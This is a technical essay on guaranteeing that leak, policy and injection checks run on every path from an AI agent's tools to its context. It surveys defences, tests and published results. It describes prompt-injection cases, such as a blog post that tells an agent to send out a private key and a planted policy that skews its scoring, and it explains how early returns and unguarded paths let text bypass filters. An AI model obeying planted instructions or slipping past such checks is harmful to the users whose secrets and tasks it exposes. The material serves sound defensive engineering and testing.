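Compilers represent a program as a graph. Each node is a step, and an arrow leads from each step to any step that can run directly after it. One node *dominates* another if every path from the start of the program to the second node goes through the first. In a filter, each required check must dominate the sink.

A small pipeline might have five nodes. *Receive* gets the tool output, *measure* compares its length with the limit, *cut* shortens it, *scan* runs leak detection, and *deliver* adds the text to the model's context. A sound version has two paths:

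```
Short text:  receive → measure → scan → deliver
Long text:   receive → measure → cut → scan → deliver
```

Both include *scan*, so it dominates *deliver*. *Cut* doesn't, because short text skips it, but cutting isn't a check. The early return in `prepare` amounts to redirecting one arrow, so that *cut* leads to *deliver*:

```
Long text:   receive → measure → cut → deliver
```

*Scan* still runs on every short text, but it no longer dominates *deliver*. A designer can test for this on paper by deleting *scan* and checking whether any path still connects *receive* to *deliver*. The faulty version still has the path for long text, while the sound version has none. A pipeline with three checks needs this test three times, because one check may dominate the sink while another doesn't.

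The graph must include arrows that are easy to overlook in the source code, such as the jump from a failing tool to an exception handler. Dominance guarantees that a check runs before delivery, but not that it covers all the text delivered. If a function scanned only the first item in a list of results and then delivered the whole list, the scan would still dominate the delivery.

Paths are also easy to miscount. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes an operating system that checks agents' tool calls in its kernel. Its author first claimed that all 123 paths from the agent to the system passed a check, but withdrew the claim after a rebuilt counting program found 59 paths, 43 of them with a check. Every tool call went through a check, but six paths through another interface had none.

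### One wrapper around every tool

The simplest way to make a check dominate the model's context is to put it around each tool when the program registers the tool:

```
1  def register(name, tool):
2      def guarded(arguments):
3          try:
4              raw = tool(arguments)
5          except Exception as error:
6              raw = "Error: " + str(error)
7          return sanitise(raw)
8      tools[name] = guarded
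```

Line 8 stores the guarded function in the table where the agent's loop gets its tools. The original function isn't in the table. Normal results and error messages both leave `guarded` through line 7, its only exit.

With this wrapper, a developer who adds a tool can't forget the checks, and an error can't bypass them. The checks also apply to tools that read saved results. But the wrapper can't prevent an early return inside `sanitise`, or stop a developer from calling the original function directly. It also doesn't cover text that reaches the model without a tool call, such as a recalled conversation.

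Some designs put the wrapper in a separate process. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes ARM, a proxy that evaluates every tool call before it reaches the tool server. This separation prevents the agent from changing the proxy's rules. The paper claims complete mediation only when ARM is the sole connection between the agent and the tool server. If an operator gave the agent a second connection to the same server, calls over that connection would bypass ARM, however well ARM's code was written.

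Zscaler's tool server has a wrapper of the first kind. According to Zscaler's *Tool-Call Audit Logging*, the function `_wrap_with_audit` wraps every tool at registration, including five that deal with the server itself. It writes an optional audit log and sanitises results even when logging is off. Combining these jobs is risky because a developer who later skips the wrapper when logging is off, thinking it unnecessary, would also remove the sanitiser.

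The sanitiser has a depth limit of 32 levels for nested data, and Zscaler doesn't specify whether it removes deeper strings or returns them unchanged. A depth limit is less dangerous here than a length limit, because someone who edits a rule's description controls its text but not how deeply the server nests it. The sanitiser also leaves field names unchanged, on the grounds that machines define them, though that isn't true of every tool.

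Operators can turn off Zscaler's sanitiser for all tools with an environment variable. Zscaler provides no command-line option for this, so that operators have to acknowledge what they are disabling, and advises using the variable only temporarily. The wrapper still runs when the variable is set, so a reviewer who finds the wrapper around every tool can't conclude that the sanitiser is on.

Uniform coverage also depends on what the wrapper does. Zscaler's sanitiser doesn't search for secrets. The notes for version 0.12.0 describe a tool that returns one-time passwords for logging out of or uninstalling software on a device, so a leak detector added to the wrapper would probably need a narrow exemption for that tool. The log is a separate place where secrets could leak. Zscaler masks logged arguments if their names contain words such as "password", but it also logs exception messages, where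 a password might appear without such a label.

*Release Notes* for the server show how a feature outside the wrapper can spread unevenly. On 12 August 2026 Zscaler added a warning about untrusted content to three tools that return text from outside the customer's organisation. Two days later it added the warning to a fourth, and on 18 August, after an audit of all such tools, to four more. If the wrapper had added the warning by default and let developers exempt individual tools, a forgotten tool would have had an unnecessary warning instead of none. (The cost is that a warning on every result would soon mean little to the model.)

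The notes also record that version 0.13.2 restored three protections that had disappeared: encrypted connections within the server, validation of the host name in requests, and the master switch for tools that change data. The sanitiser isn't among them, so there is no sign that it was lost, but a rewrite can drop a wrapper as easily as a host check.

### Is one gate a single point of failure?

If every tool shares one wrapper, a fault in it affects every tool. Suppose an agent has 20 routes to the model, each with a separately written wrapper that has an independent 1% chance of a gap. The chance of at least one gap is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. A single shared wrapper of the same quality has a 1% chance of a gap, but that gap would expose all 20 routes. The expected number of exposed routes is 0.2 in both cases.

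The shared gate is still usually more secure than separate gates on each route, because an attacker needs only one open route. Developers can also spend more time on one gate than on each of 20. The objection does justify adding a second check further along, such as ZeroClaw's guard on outgoing replies, so that text has to get past both.

### A type for checked text

A wrapper controls where text comes from. Types can control where it goes. Many programming languages let a developer define separate types for unchecked and checked text, and the compiler then refuses to mix them up. In Rust, the language of ZeptoClaw and IronClaw, the outline would be:

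```
mod pipeline {
    pub struct Checked { text: String }

    pub fn inspect(raw: Unchecked) -> Checked { ... }
}

fn add_to_context(text: Checked) { ... }
```

The `text` field is private, so only code inside the `pipeline` module can create a `Checked` value. Tools return `Unchecked`, and `add_to_context` accepts only `Checked`. For now, `inspect` returns a fixed notice in place of blocked text.

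If a developer writes a branch outside the module that shortens long text and passes the result to `add_to_context`, the program doesn't compile. IronClaw's old error branch wouldn't have compiled either if its message function had accepted only checked text. The type also addresses the case where only one item in a list is inspected, because each item would need its own `Checked` value.

An early return in the module's own `inspect` could still put unscanned text into a `Checked` value, and the compiler would accept it. The module should therefore be small and create `Checked` values on only one line, after all the checks. Truncating checked text can return `Checked`, but decoding it should return `Unchecked` because decoding can reveal a key.

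Storage is another weak point. Text read back from a file should be `Unchecked` again, because the file or the operator's policy may have changed. Rust libraries can generate code that loads a type directly from stored data, and a developer who enabled this for `Checked` would let any file produce a `Checked` value. In TypeScript, a developer can declare that a value has a certain type, and Python doesn't enforce type annotations when a program runs.

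One type for all sinks is also too coarse if the sinks need different checks. A hospital's scheduling agent may need to show a patient's name to a nurse but keep it out of the log. Separate types for the two sinks would prevent the program from logging text that was approved only for the nurse.

The type proves only that the program called `inspect`, not that `inspect` worked correctly. Before version 0.15.0, the audit log in Zscaler's server showed an empty list of arguments for every call, because the wrapper ran each time but looked for arguments in a form that the server didn't use. A sanitiser could likewise run on every result but look in the wrong place.

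The documentation for ai-tool-guard warns of a smaller case. If a developer adds a pattern without the flag for repeated matches, the filter replaces only the first match in each string, so a second key stays in the string even though the filter ran and reported a redaction. No type would catch this, but the type does leave only the quality of the checks in question, which a developer can measure on sample texts without searching the program for unguarded routes.

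### A result without text

`inspect` can return a result type that makes it impossible to deliver blocked text by mistake:

```
enum Outcome {
    Clean(Checked),
    Altered(Checked),
    Blocked(Reason),
    NotCompleted(Reason),
}
```

An `Outcome` is exactly one of these four alternatives, and only `Clean` and `Altered` hold any text. To deliver it, the calling code has to say what happens in each case:

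```
match inspect(raw) {
    Clean(text) | Altered(text) => add_to_context(text),
    Blocked(why) | NotCompleted(why) => add_notice(why),
}
```

Rust rejects a `match` that leaves out an alternative, so a developer can't forget to handle `NotCompleted`. If someone later adds a fifth alternative, the compiler points to every place that has to handle it, unless a catch-all case already covers it.

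ZeptoClaw's failed-validation exit returned the text alongside a "blocked" flag that callers had to check. With `Outcome`, there would be no text to send. A check could still repeat the mistake in `has_problem` by turning its own timeout into `Clean`. `Reason` should be a fixed list of codes, because a free-text field could contain part of the blocked output.

The caller may also have kept the original result. In the Archestra bypass, a function returned no replacements and the program sent the raw result. Rust helps because passing `raw` to `inspect` transfers ownership, so the compiler rejects later uses of `raw`. A developer could still copy the text first, but `add_to_context` wouldn't accept the copy.

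ai-tool-guard applies part of this idea in TypeScript. Its filters form a chain, and each returns "pass", "redact" or "block" together with an output, which becomes the input of the next filter. When a filter returns "block", the chain stops and returns a null output, with the name of the filter that blocked it. The chain supplies the null itself, so a custom filter that carelessly returns "block" together with the text doesn't leak it.

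The chain has no verdict for an incomplete check. If a custom filter calls a scanning service and the service times out, the filter must still return one of the three verdicts, and a developer who wants to keep the agent running is tempted to choose "pass". A filter may also return "pass" with changed text, which the chain forwards without necessarily recording the change as a redaction.

Coverage also depends on configuration. In the documented examples, developers list the output filters separately for each tool, so they can leave one out when they add a new tool. The chain runs after a tool succeeds, so other code has to handle error messages. In one example, a filter masks personal data for everyone except administrators. That exemption is an early return inside the filter, which is safer than an early return in the chain because a secrets filter listed alongside the masking filter would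 still run.

### Ten hooks and the cost of scanning

*OpenClaw PRISM* (Li, March 2026) describes a plugin that runs checks throughout the agent's cycle. It attaches to OpenClaw at ten hooks, points where OpenClaw lets outside code run. The hooks cover incoming messages, prompt construction, tool calls, tool results, outgoing messages, the creation of sub-agents, the end of a session and the startup of OpenClaw. If one hook misses an attack, a later one may still stop it.

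However, some paths reach a sink without passing every check. When one of the configured tools returns a result, the plugin first scores the text with quick pattern rules, which Li calls heuristics. Only text with a suspicious score goes to a slower scanner, which can consult a language model, so planted instructions that the heuristics miss never reach the scanner at that hook. If the scanner fails, the plugin lets the result through but raises the session's risk score, which blocks risky tools once it is high enough.

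Li tested five configurations on the same 80 cases, using a small local model, qwen3:8b, as the scanner's judge. The counts here were calculated from the reported rates.

| Configuration | Attacks blocked, of 44 | Harmless cases blocked, of 36 | Time within which 95% of cases finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| No PRISM | 0 | 0 | 0.007 ms |
| Heuristics only | 18 | 8 | 0.046 ms |
| Plugin | 20 | 7 | 0.6 ms |
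| Plugin and scanner | 24 | 5 | 12.5 s |
| Full PRISM | 42 | 5 | 15.8 s |

The increase from 24 to 42 blocked attacks comes from enforcing access rules, not from reading text more carefully. Of the 80 cases, 18 test access rules, such as those against calls from unauthorised users and forbidden commands. Only the full configuration enforces these rules, through its proxy, and it got all 18 right. On the other 26 attacks, full PRISM blocked 24, the same number as the plugin and scanner.

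These figures are weak evidence about real attacks. Li wrote the cases by hand and calls the results preliminary. In a separate run without a working model, the heuristics caught 10 of 16 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 14 harmless texts. If the plugin uses the same threshold, the six attacks that the heuristics missed would never have reached its scanner.

The last column of the table shows why Li restricted the scanner. If each of the 200 results in a long task took 12.5 seconds to scan, scanning would add about 42 minutes. With full PRISM, the median case took 1.8 milliseconds, because most cases never reached the local model.

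A developer can run the fast checks on everything, even when one check is slow, because the whole plugin finished 95% of cases in under a millisecond without a scanner. Checks that read the same text can also run in parallel, which limits the delay to that of the slowest check. If that is still too long, the operator can decide not to require injection scanning for a certain sink. That decision should be part of the policy, where a reviewer can see it, rather than a side effect of a branch in the code.

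### Plugins that add sinks

Types and wrappers protect only the sinks that the developer knows about. A plugin can open its own network connection or write its own log without calling `add_to_context`. Giving plugins only text that has already passed the checks partly solves this, because a masked key stays masked whatever the plugin does with the text. It doesn't protect material that the plugin collects for itself.

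Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, address that problem by analysing the plugin's code. A program lists every effect that the tool's source code could have on files or the network. In their main example, this reveals that a tool described as writing a file also sends usage statistics over the network. Some effects are acceptable only for certain file paths or addresses, so the tool's developer wraps each one in a small sandbox that checks the actual path or address against the policy for that call. The analysis also confirms that no effect lies outside a sandbox.

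Adam and colleagues replayed recorded sessions in three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version, and checked whether each defence made the right decision in the six cases. A fixed sandbox around the whole server was right in three, no better than having no protection. The analysis alone was right in five. Its one error was to block a legitimate file write because it couldn't determine the path in advance. The analysis and small sandboxes together were right in all six.

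Every call in this test came with the correct policy, so the test covered only enforcement, and six cases are too few to estimate a success rate. The prototype handles tools written in Rust. The researchers expect more false alarms in Python and JavaScript, which are harder to analyse. The method restricts a tool's effects but not the content of its output, so a tool with no forbidden effects can still return a page with planted instructions.

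A monitor outside the program doesn't need the plugin's source code. *Kairos* (2026) places one on the host computer, where it intercepts all the agent's input and output. The monitor can allow, refuse or hold an effect. It holds a file change by applying it to a copy that only the agent can see, and it holds a network request at the boundary. It can therefore delay a decision without ending the task. However, *Kairos* acknowledges that the monitor can only approximate where data came from and can't determine in advance everything the user intends.

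### Rules for tool calls

All of these constructions ensure that a scan runs, but the scan can still miss a cleverly worded instruction. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, April 2026) relies less on recognising such text. It argues that tool outputs are too long and varied to inspect exhaustively, so a defence should instead check what the agent tries to do next.

Before the agent calls any tool, ClawGuard has the model derive rules from the user's request, listing the files, websites and commands the task needs. The user confirms these rules. ClawGuard then checks every tool call against them and against fixed rules that the task can't override, such as a ban on reading stored credentials. It blocks forbidden calls, allows listed ones, and asks the user about the rest.

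In one worked example, a blog post contains an instruction to send a private key to an outside server. The model reads the post and attempts the command, but the rules block it. The rules don't depend on a scan, so they would have blocked the command even if an early return had let the post skip every injection scanner.

The rules can't hide a key that appears in a permitted file, so ClawGuard also masks secrets in tool output. The published algorithm has four exits. Three return nothing because ClawGuard rejected a skill (an add-on with instructions for the agent) or blocked the call, and the fourth returns the masked output. Every path that returns text therefore passes through masking.

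Zhao and colleagues measured how often ClawGuard prevented an attack, with GPT-5.4 judging the outcome. On three benchmarks of instructions in web pages and local content, the five undefended models already resisted at least 92.78% of attacks. ClawGuard raised this to 100% in all but two of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, which reached 99.08% and 99.82%. (The paper's introduction claims 100% for all 15.) The gains were larger when attackers hid instructions in skills or tool descriptions:

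| Benchmark | Attacks prevented, no defence | Attacks prevented, ClawGuard |
|---|---|---|
| SkillInject | 56.67% | 86.67% |
| MCPTox | 62.10% | 89.50% |
| MCPSecurityBench | 75.86% | 94.21% |

These figures are averages over five models whose results differ widely. Without a defense, DeepSeek-V3.2 prevented 25% of SkillInject attacks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 prevented 97.62%. All five models are at least several months old.

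The experiments also refused every request for the user's approval, which is the safest possible response. Under that policy, the agents kept on average 87.4% of their normal success on ordinary tasks. When the researchers allowed up to three approvals per task, this rose to 95.1%, but they did not measure security with a user who sometimes approves. With real users, protection may be weaker than the experiments measured, or the agents may keep less than 95.1% of their normal success.

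Six SkillInject attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 despite ClawGuard. According to the paper's analysis, the same six worked on the other models, but the results table shows no successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so this can't be true of all five models. In one attack, a planted company policy made the agent give environmentally friendly websites a high score without reviewing them. The agent made no forbidden tool call, so ClawGuard's rules did not block the attack.

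*Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for writing the rules a monitor enforces, notes that a monitor can't make up for a requirement missing from its policy. It adds that a compromised address book can supply a wrong address even when the monitor correctly follows its rule for looking up addresses.

### Tracking where data came from

Some designs record each value's provenance, or source, and use it to decide whether a tool may receive the value. A filter might accept an email address that the user typed as a recipient but reject one from a fetched web page. ARM keeps a graph of these sources and uses it to make decisions about tool calls. The filter doesn't have to recognise an instruction as malicious, as long as the program never loses track of the source.

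A value can come from a trusted source and still be wrong for the task, such as a real colleague's address on an email meant for somebody else. Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026) tested this weakness of provenance checks in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. Their system, IntentFlow, therefore checks important arguments against both their provenance and a record of what the user asked for.

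A defence based on provenance alone let through all 50 attacks that used trusted but unauthorised values, while IntentFlow blocked them all. The first result is close to true by definition, because a provenance check accepts trusted values. A stricter design modelled on CaMeL, which handles the user's request separately from untrusted data, also blocked all 50 attacks, but it rejected 16 of 50 harmless tasks. Many operators would look for a way to switch off a filter with that rejection rate.

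## Testing for skipped checks, and what a pass is worth

A pipeline can pass all its tests and still contain an early return. ZeptoClaw 0.7.6, for example, has no test that puts a secret in an oversized output.

The developers did test some combinations. One test puts a planted instruction and a private key into the same text and confirms that the leak detector blocks it. A test that combines a secret with excess length is hardly longer. In this invented example, the detector has a pattern for the dummy key:

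```
1  def test_long_output_with_key():
2      text = "KEY-EXAMPLE-0000\n" + sentences(2_000)
3      result = scan(text, limit=1_000)
4      assert "KEY-EXAMPLE-0000" not in result.content
5      assert size(result.content) > 500
```

`sentences` produces the given number of bytes of ordinary prose. Line 5 is needed because a function that returned nothing would pass line 4. The filler has to be varied because a validator like the one in ZeptoClaw checks for repetition and may reject the text before leak detection runs.

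### The padding property

This test covers one instance of a general rule: adding harmless text must never cause the pipeline to deliver an item that it would otherwise have caught. Let P(t) be what the pipeline delivers for a tool output t, and let s be an item in t that a check catches, so that s is absent from P(t). Then s must also be absent from P(a + t + b) for all harmless texts a and b. The pipeline can satisfy this by masking s, blocking the whole text or cutting s off. (If injection scanning only attaches warnings, s may appear, but only with its warning.)

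Software testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. It compares the results for two related inputs, so the tester doesn't need to know the exact correct output for either. *MTTM* (2023) applied eleven such relations to filters for toxic messages, changing each message in ways that left it toxic. The filters' error rates reached 83.9% for Google, 82.5% for Huawei and 51% for Baidu. Those products are more than three years old, and the changes altered the toxic text itself. Filters should withstand padding much more easily, because it leaves the item unchanged.

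The filler must not touch the item, though. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026) tested three secret scanners on synthetic keys placed in twelve kinds of surroundings. One of them, Gitleaks, recognised nine types of key in an ordinary assignment but only three when the key stood directly before a closing parenthesis. The patterns for the other six accept only certain characters after the key, which don't include parentheses or commas. Adding a comma directly after a key can therefore hide it from a scanner that has read the whole text. If the filler starts on a new line, these patterns still match, and a failure points to the program's control flow.

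Checks that use a language model can change their verdict when harmless text is added, even if that text is separate from the request. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five such models on 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia passages added. The verdict changed for 10.9% of requests on average, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. Adding just one passage caused most of the effect, so length was probably not the main cause.

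Those models looked for harmful requests rather than planted instructions, but the result makes a padding test ambiguous. If a model-based scanner fails to flag a padded instruction, the tester can't tell whether the program skipped the scanner or the scanner ran but returned a different verdict. A developer can test only the paths by replacing each check with a simple stand-in that searches for a fixed dummy marker. If the marker then reaches the sink, either the stand-in never read it or the program didn't act on its verdict.

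### Fifty-four cases

Three checks, six paths and three sizes give 3 × 6 × 3 = 54 cases. For a pipeline that cuts at 100,000 bytes and delivers to the model's context, they could be:

| Dimension | Values |
|---|---|
| Check and its marker | Leak detection (`LEAK-TEST-01`), policy check (`POLICY-TEST-01`), injection scanning (`INSTRUCTION-TEST-01`) |
| Path | Ordinary result, error message, result of an exempted tool, structured field, saved result read back, old result from the conversation history |
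| Size, including the marker | 99,999 bytes, 100,000 bytes, 100,001 bytes |

Each case contains only one marker, because if the leak detector blocks the output, the pipeline legitimately skips the later checks. The marker goes at the start, since this pipeline cuts off the end. The middle size catches a confusion between "over the limit" and "at the limit".

The cases that fail indicate where the fault is:

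| Failing cases | Number | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Every check on every path, above the limit | 18 | The length branch returns before the checks |
| Every check at every size, for error messages only | 9 | The error branch skips the pipeline |
| One check on every path, above the limit | 6 | A branch skips that check for long text |
| One check on every path, at every size | 18 | The check is off, or the program ignores its verdict |

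The overall pass rate is much less informative. A program that never checks error messages passes 45 of the 54 cases, or 83%, although that path is open. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tests planted instructions against live agents with a larger matrix of seven places to plant an instruction, twelve techniques and five goals. That would make 420 cases, but only 169 were feasible. Of these, 150 come from email, local documents and public notes, so the overall attack success rates of 10.7% to 29.6% mostly reflect those three. Instructions posted in a group chat succeeded with every model tested. Testers should therefore report each path separately and give a reason for every combination they leave out.

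The tests should also include a control that switches off each check in turn and confirms that its marker reaches the sink. If it doesn't, the test may be looking in the wrong place. Mishra describes a subtler error in an early version of the test program, which stored each key in a variable named `SECRET`. The scanner's generic rules matched that name, so every key seemed to be detected even though some of the specific rules were failing. Each test case should therefore also confirm that the intended check reported the marker.

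A program with several size limits needs 54 cases for each limit, which is practical because the stand-ins only search for fixed strings. A second run with three-byte characters as filler would also catch cuts that fall inside a character.

Passing every case shows only that these six paths are sound under the tested conditions. The matrix doesn't cover a path the developer has forgotten, or a branch that depends on something other than size, such as the time of day. It also doesn't cover a runtime under an attacker's control, which may forge requests, replay old approvals or guess the references to protected data. Ma and Schmid include a separate suite for that case.

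### Inserting an early return on purpose

Mutation testing measures whether a set of tests would detect a fault. The developer, or a tool, makes a mutant, which is a copy of the program with one small fault, and runs all the tests on it. If at least one test fails, the tests have detected the mutant. If all pass, the mutant survives, and the same fault could enter the real program unnoticed.

For the repaired `prepare` function, the obvious mutants return the text early when it exceeds the limit. Suppose all six paths go through `prepare`.

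| Position of the inserted return | Checks skipped | Cases that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Directly after the cut | All three | 18 |
| After leak detection | Policy check, injection scanning | 12 |
| After the policy check | Injection scanning | 6 |

A set of tests that put only secrets into long outputs would detect the first mutant and miss the other two.

Mutants can also expose assertions that are too weak. One ZeptoClaw test switches leak detection off, passes in an API key and asserts only that the function did not block the text. But the function masks keys of that type and never blocks them, as the masking test confirms. A mutant that ignored the switch and kept leak detection on would therefore pass. Asserting that the key appears unchanged in the result would fix the test.

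A person has to review the surviving mutants, because some are harmless. For example, an early return for empty text changes nothing, since there is nothing to check. The method also covers only the faults that somebody inserts. If a plugin has its own connection to the model, testing mutants of `prepare` does not test that connection.

Repairs need the full set of tests too. Mishra tried two corrections for a pattern fault that made one scanner miss keys ending in a hyphen. Both fixed it, but one that had looked right on inspection stopped two of the scanner's rules from detecting a key followed by a hyphen. A developer who moves an early return should likewise rerun all 54 cases, including those that passed before.

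### Searching the code for unguarded paths

Static data-flow analysis examines the source code without running it. The developer lists the sources (here, the functions that return tool output), the sinks, and the functions that make text safe, called sanitisers or barriers. The tool follows each value through assignments and function calls and reports every path from a source to a sink that crosses no barrier. This automates the test for dominance and covers paths that no test has run.

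The result depends heavily on where the developer places the barriers. If `prepare` as a whole is the barrier, the tool treats everything `prepare` returns as safe and misses the early return. If `mask_secrets` is the barrier, the tool should report the path through the length branch. Each check needs its own search. For the policy check, the barrier is the branch that the program takes after a "no", because `breaks_policy` returns only yes or no and the text never passes through it.

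Evidence on general-purpose scanners suggests that many of the reports will be wrong. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a security survey of MCP servers, checked a sample of 294 findings from its own static scanner against manual labels. The scanner's findings were correct 79% to 93% of the time for faults with a narrow signature in the code, such as a dependency without a fixed version, but only 17% to 24% of the time for faults that depend on how the program later uses a value, such as whether a string reaches a shell. A skipped check is closer to the second kind, although a search written for one program and its actual barriers may do considerably better.

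A language model can also review the code. *RealVuln* (2026) compared scanners on 26 code repositories and found that the rule-based ones had low precision (the share of reports that are correct) and low recall (the share of real faults found). Claude Sonnet 4.6, since superseded, had a precision of 78.5% and a recall of 49.8%. It missed about half of the faults, so a clean review is weak evidence that the code has none.

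Even a perfect data-flow tool can't show that a barrier works, because it assumes that whatever the developer has marked as a barrier does work. These tools can also lose track of text that passes through a file, another process or a plugin that the program loads while running. IronClaw's sanitising function is in a separately released package, so an analysis of the main program alone would have to assume that the function runs its checks.

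### A record for every delivery

Tests and code analysis come before release. To find out what happens afterwards, the function that delivers text can write a record each time:

```
Delivery 8812: ordinary result to model's context
Text: 100,000 bytes
Leak detection:      altered, read 100,000 bytes
Policy check:        clean, read 100,000 bytes
Injection scanning:  not completed, read 2,048 bytes
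Delivered:           yes
```

In this invented record, the classifier read only the start of the text, but the program delivered all of it. An automatic alert only has to test whether the program delivered text when a required check had not completed. To make that test reliable, each verdict should start as "not completed", and only the check itself should be able to change it.

The record should also identify the text that each check read, in case a later step changed it. A keyed hash, a short fingerprint that can't be recomputed without a secret key, does this without storing the text. An ordinary hash would be risky for short outputs, because anyone with the log could hash likely passwords and compare the results.

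A code path that bypasses the delivering function leaves no record. The operator can detect this by comparing the number of tool results in each request to the model with the number of records. Having more results than records indicates a bypass. This check catches a bypass only after real traffic has used it, so the first leak may already have happened.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

An operator who writes the records can also falsify them. Users of somebody else's agent therefore have only the operator's word that a filter is running. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, address this with a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that the computer's hardware protects from the rest of the machine. Their system works as follows:

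1. The developer publishes a wrapper program that contains the filter and passes the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs through it.
2. The environment loads this program and computes a hash of its code.
3. The developer adds the private parts of the agent, such as its prompt, which stay secret.
4. For each response, the environment signs a document that contains the code hash and a hash of the user's input and the response.
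5. The user verifies the signature, compares the code hash with that of the published program, and compares the other hash with the conversation.

A valid document proves that this exact program produced this response. When Jin and colleagues tested the system by tampering with it, verification detected a modified filter in all 10 trials, a changed document in all 100, and a changed response in all 100.

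The paper measures the overhead with OpenClaw agents on Amazon's cloud. Running the filter and generating the response took 25% to 38% longer with the protected environment than without it. It gives an average of 34%, although the mean of the four measurements it lists is 30%. Signing added about 98 milliseconds and verification about 5. The larger server cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or about $138 instead of $7.50 for a 30-day month.

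Jin and colleagues warn against presenting the proof as proof of safety. In their experiments, one filter, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe content. Because the filter's code is public, a dishonest developer can look for ways to get harmful responses past it. An agent that can run commands inside the environment might also get around the filter, so Jin and colleagues suggest restricting the private part to text the machine can't execute. Users also have to trust the cloud provider.

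The proof covers the program as written, including its faults. If the wrapper contained the early return from `prepare`, every response that took that path would still come with a valid proof. The same is true of a wrapper that treats a scanner's timeout as a clean verdict, a realistic concern because Llama Guard ran as an outside service in these experiments. But the code is public, so anyone can run the 54 cases on it and then verify that the operator uses the same version.

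### Coverage and detection

A filter's protection depends on how much harmful text the check reads and how much of that it recognises. Let u be the share of harmful outputs that skip the check, and d the share of the remaining ones that it catches. The filter misses all of the first group and a share 1 − d of the second:

missed = u + (1 − u)(1 − d)

If 2% of harmful outputs skip the check (u = 0.02) and the detector catches 90% of the rest (d = 0.9), the filter misses 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.118, or 11.8%, of harmful outputs. Closing the bypass would reduce this to 10%, while raising d to 0.95 and leaving the bypass open would reduce it to 6.9%. On these figures, a developer with limited time should improve the detector first.

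That conclusion depends on u staying at 0.02, which is a reasonable assumption for accidental leaks because nobody chooses the path they take. Even then, u may exceed the share of all outputs that are too long, because keys turn up in logs and configuration dumps, which are often long. But an attacker can pick the path deliberately. The length limit may be visible in public source code, and if it isn't, the attacker can try a short page, then a long one, and keep using whichever works.

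If half of all harmful outputs come from people who know about the bypass and the other half never hit it by chance, u is 0.5 and the filter misses 55%. As more attackers learn of the bypass, u and the share missed both approach 1, however good the detector is. An operator can't predict this rise from normal traffic. Delivery records may show that 2% of outputs skip a check, but they cover past outputs, most of them harmless. For planted instructions, it is safer to assume that u is 1 for any bypass an outsider can trigger.

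### What secret scanners catch

Passing the matrix is evidence that u is zero on the tested paths, so d is the remaining variable. Published values for d vary widely with the test material.

Mishra tested scanners on 400 synthetic keys of ten types. Gitleaks found 80% or 90% of them, depending on how realistically the keys were structured, TruffleHog found 60%, and Mishra's own scanner found them all. But each scanner found either all 40 keys of a type or none, so the test has only ten independent observations, and Mishra declines to rank the tools. TruffleHog also relies on nearby credentials. In a further test, it detected 67% of keys that stood alone in a file and 83% of keys in a realistic settings file, so it has less context to use when a tool returns a single value.

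The figures were lower on real secrets. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) ran nine scanners on 194 values from live web applications. TruffleHog found 36.6% of them, with a precision of 89.9%. SecretSifter, which had the best balance of the two measures, found 77.8%, with a precision of 86.3%. A language model helped compile the list of correct answers, which may have missed some secrets. SecretSifter's paper, *SecretSifter* (2026), uses a similar collection of 198 values, so it adds little independent evidence. It does show a limit of pattern matching, since the scanners that rely only on patterns found none of the 37 encrypted values.

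All these tests used source code or web traffic. None measured a leak detector on the output of an agent's tools.

### What injection detectors catch

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen detectors of planted instructions on tool output. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, once with clean data and once with planted instructions, and counted an output as injected if it differed from the clean one. Liu set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, and also ran the detectors on BIPIA, an older benchmark of emails, tables and code.

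In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested seven detectors on a collection of mostly prompts rather than tool output. They ran the ready-made detectors at their default settings. The table shows the share of attacks caught by four detectors, two of which appear in both studies.

| Detector | AgentDojo (Liu) | τ-bench (Liu) | BIPIA (Liu) | PIDS-Bench (Shire and Kim) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | Not tested |
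| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 36.9% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | Not tested |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 85.8% |

ProtectAI's detector is far better than Prompt Guard 2 in one study and far worse in the other. Part of the difference comes from the thresholds, since at its default setting ProtectAI's detector also flagged 21.6% of a set of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts. The rest probably comes from the kind of text tested. Liu found that PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, which explains its high score on BIPIA. Liu found no overlap between Horizon-Labs's data and any of the benchmarks searched, but the detector's developers had trained it on similar tool outputs.

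A false alarm rate of 1% is still high for an agent. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a task with 200 tool results is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. Several detectors had much higher false alarm rates at their default thresholds. ProtectAI's detector flagged 30.1% of harmless AgentDojo outputs, which would have interrupted 69.1% of the tasks. PIGuard flagged a message confirming a password change.

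Some of these misses may have occurred because the detector never processed the instruction. Liu ran each detector as its documentation describes, and most of them truncate text that is longer than their window. An instruction past the cutoff counts as undetected. A developer who splits long outputs into pieces that fit the window might therefore get a higher d from the same detector, but also more false alarms.

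A pipeline built around PIGuard could pass all 54 cases and still miss 97.9% of attacks like those in AgentDojo. Adding a 2% bypass would barely change that figure. With Horizon-Labs, the same bypass would raise the share of attacks missed from 17.8% to 19.4%, and an attacker who deliberately targeted the bypass would raise the share to 100%.

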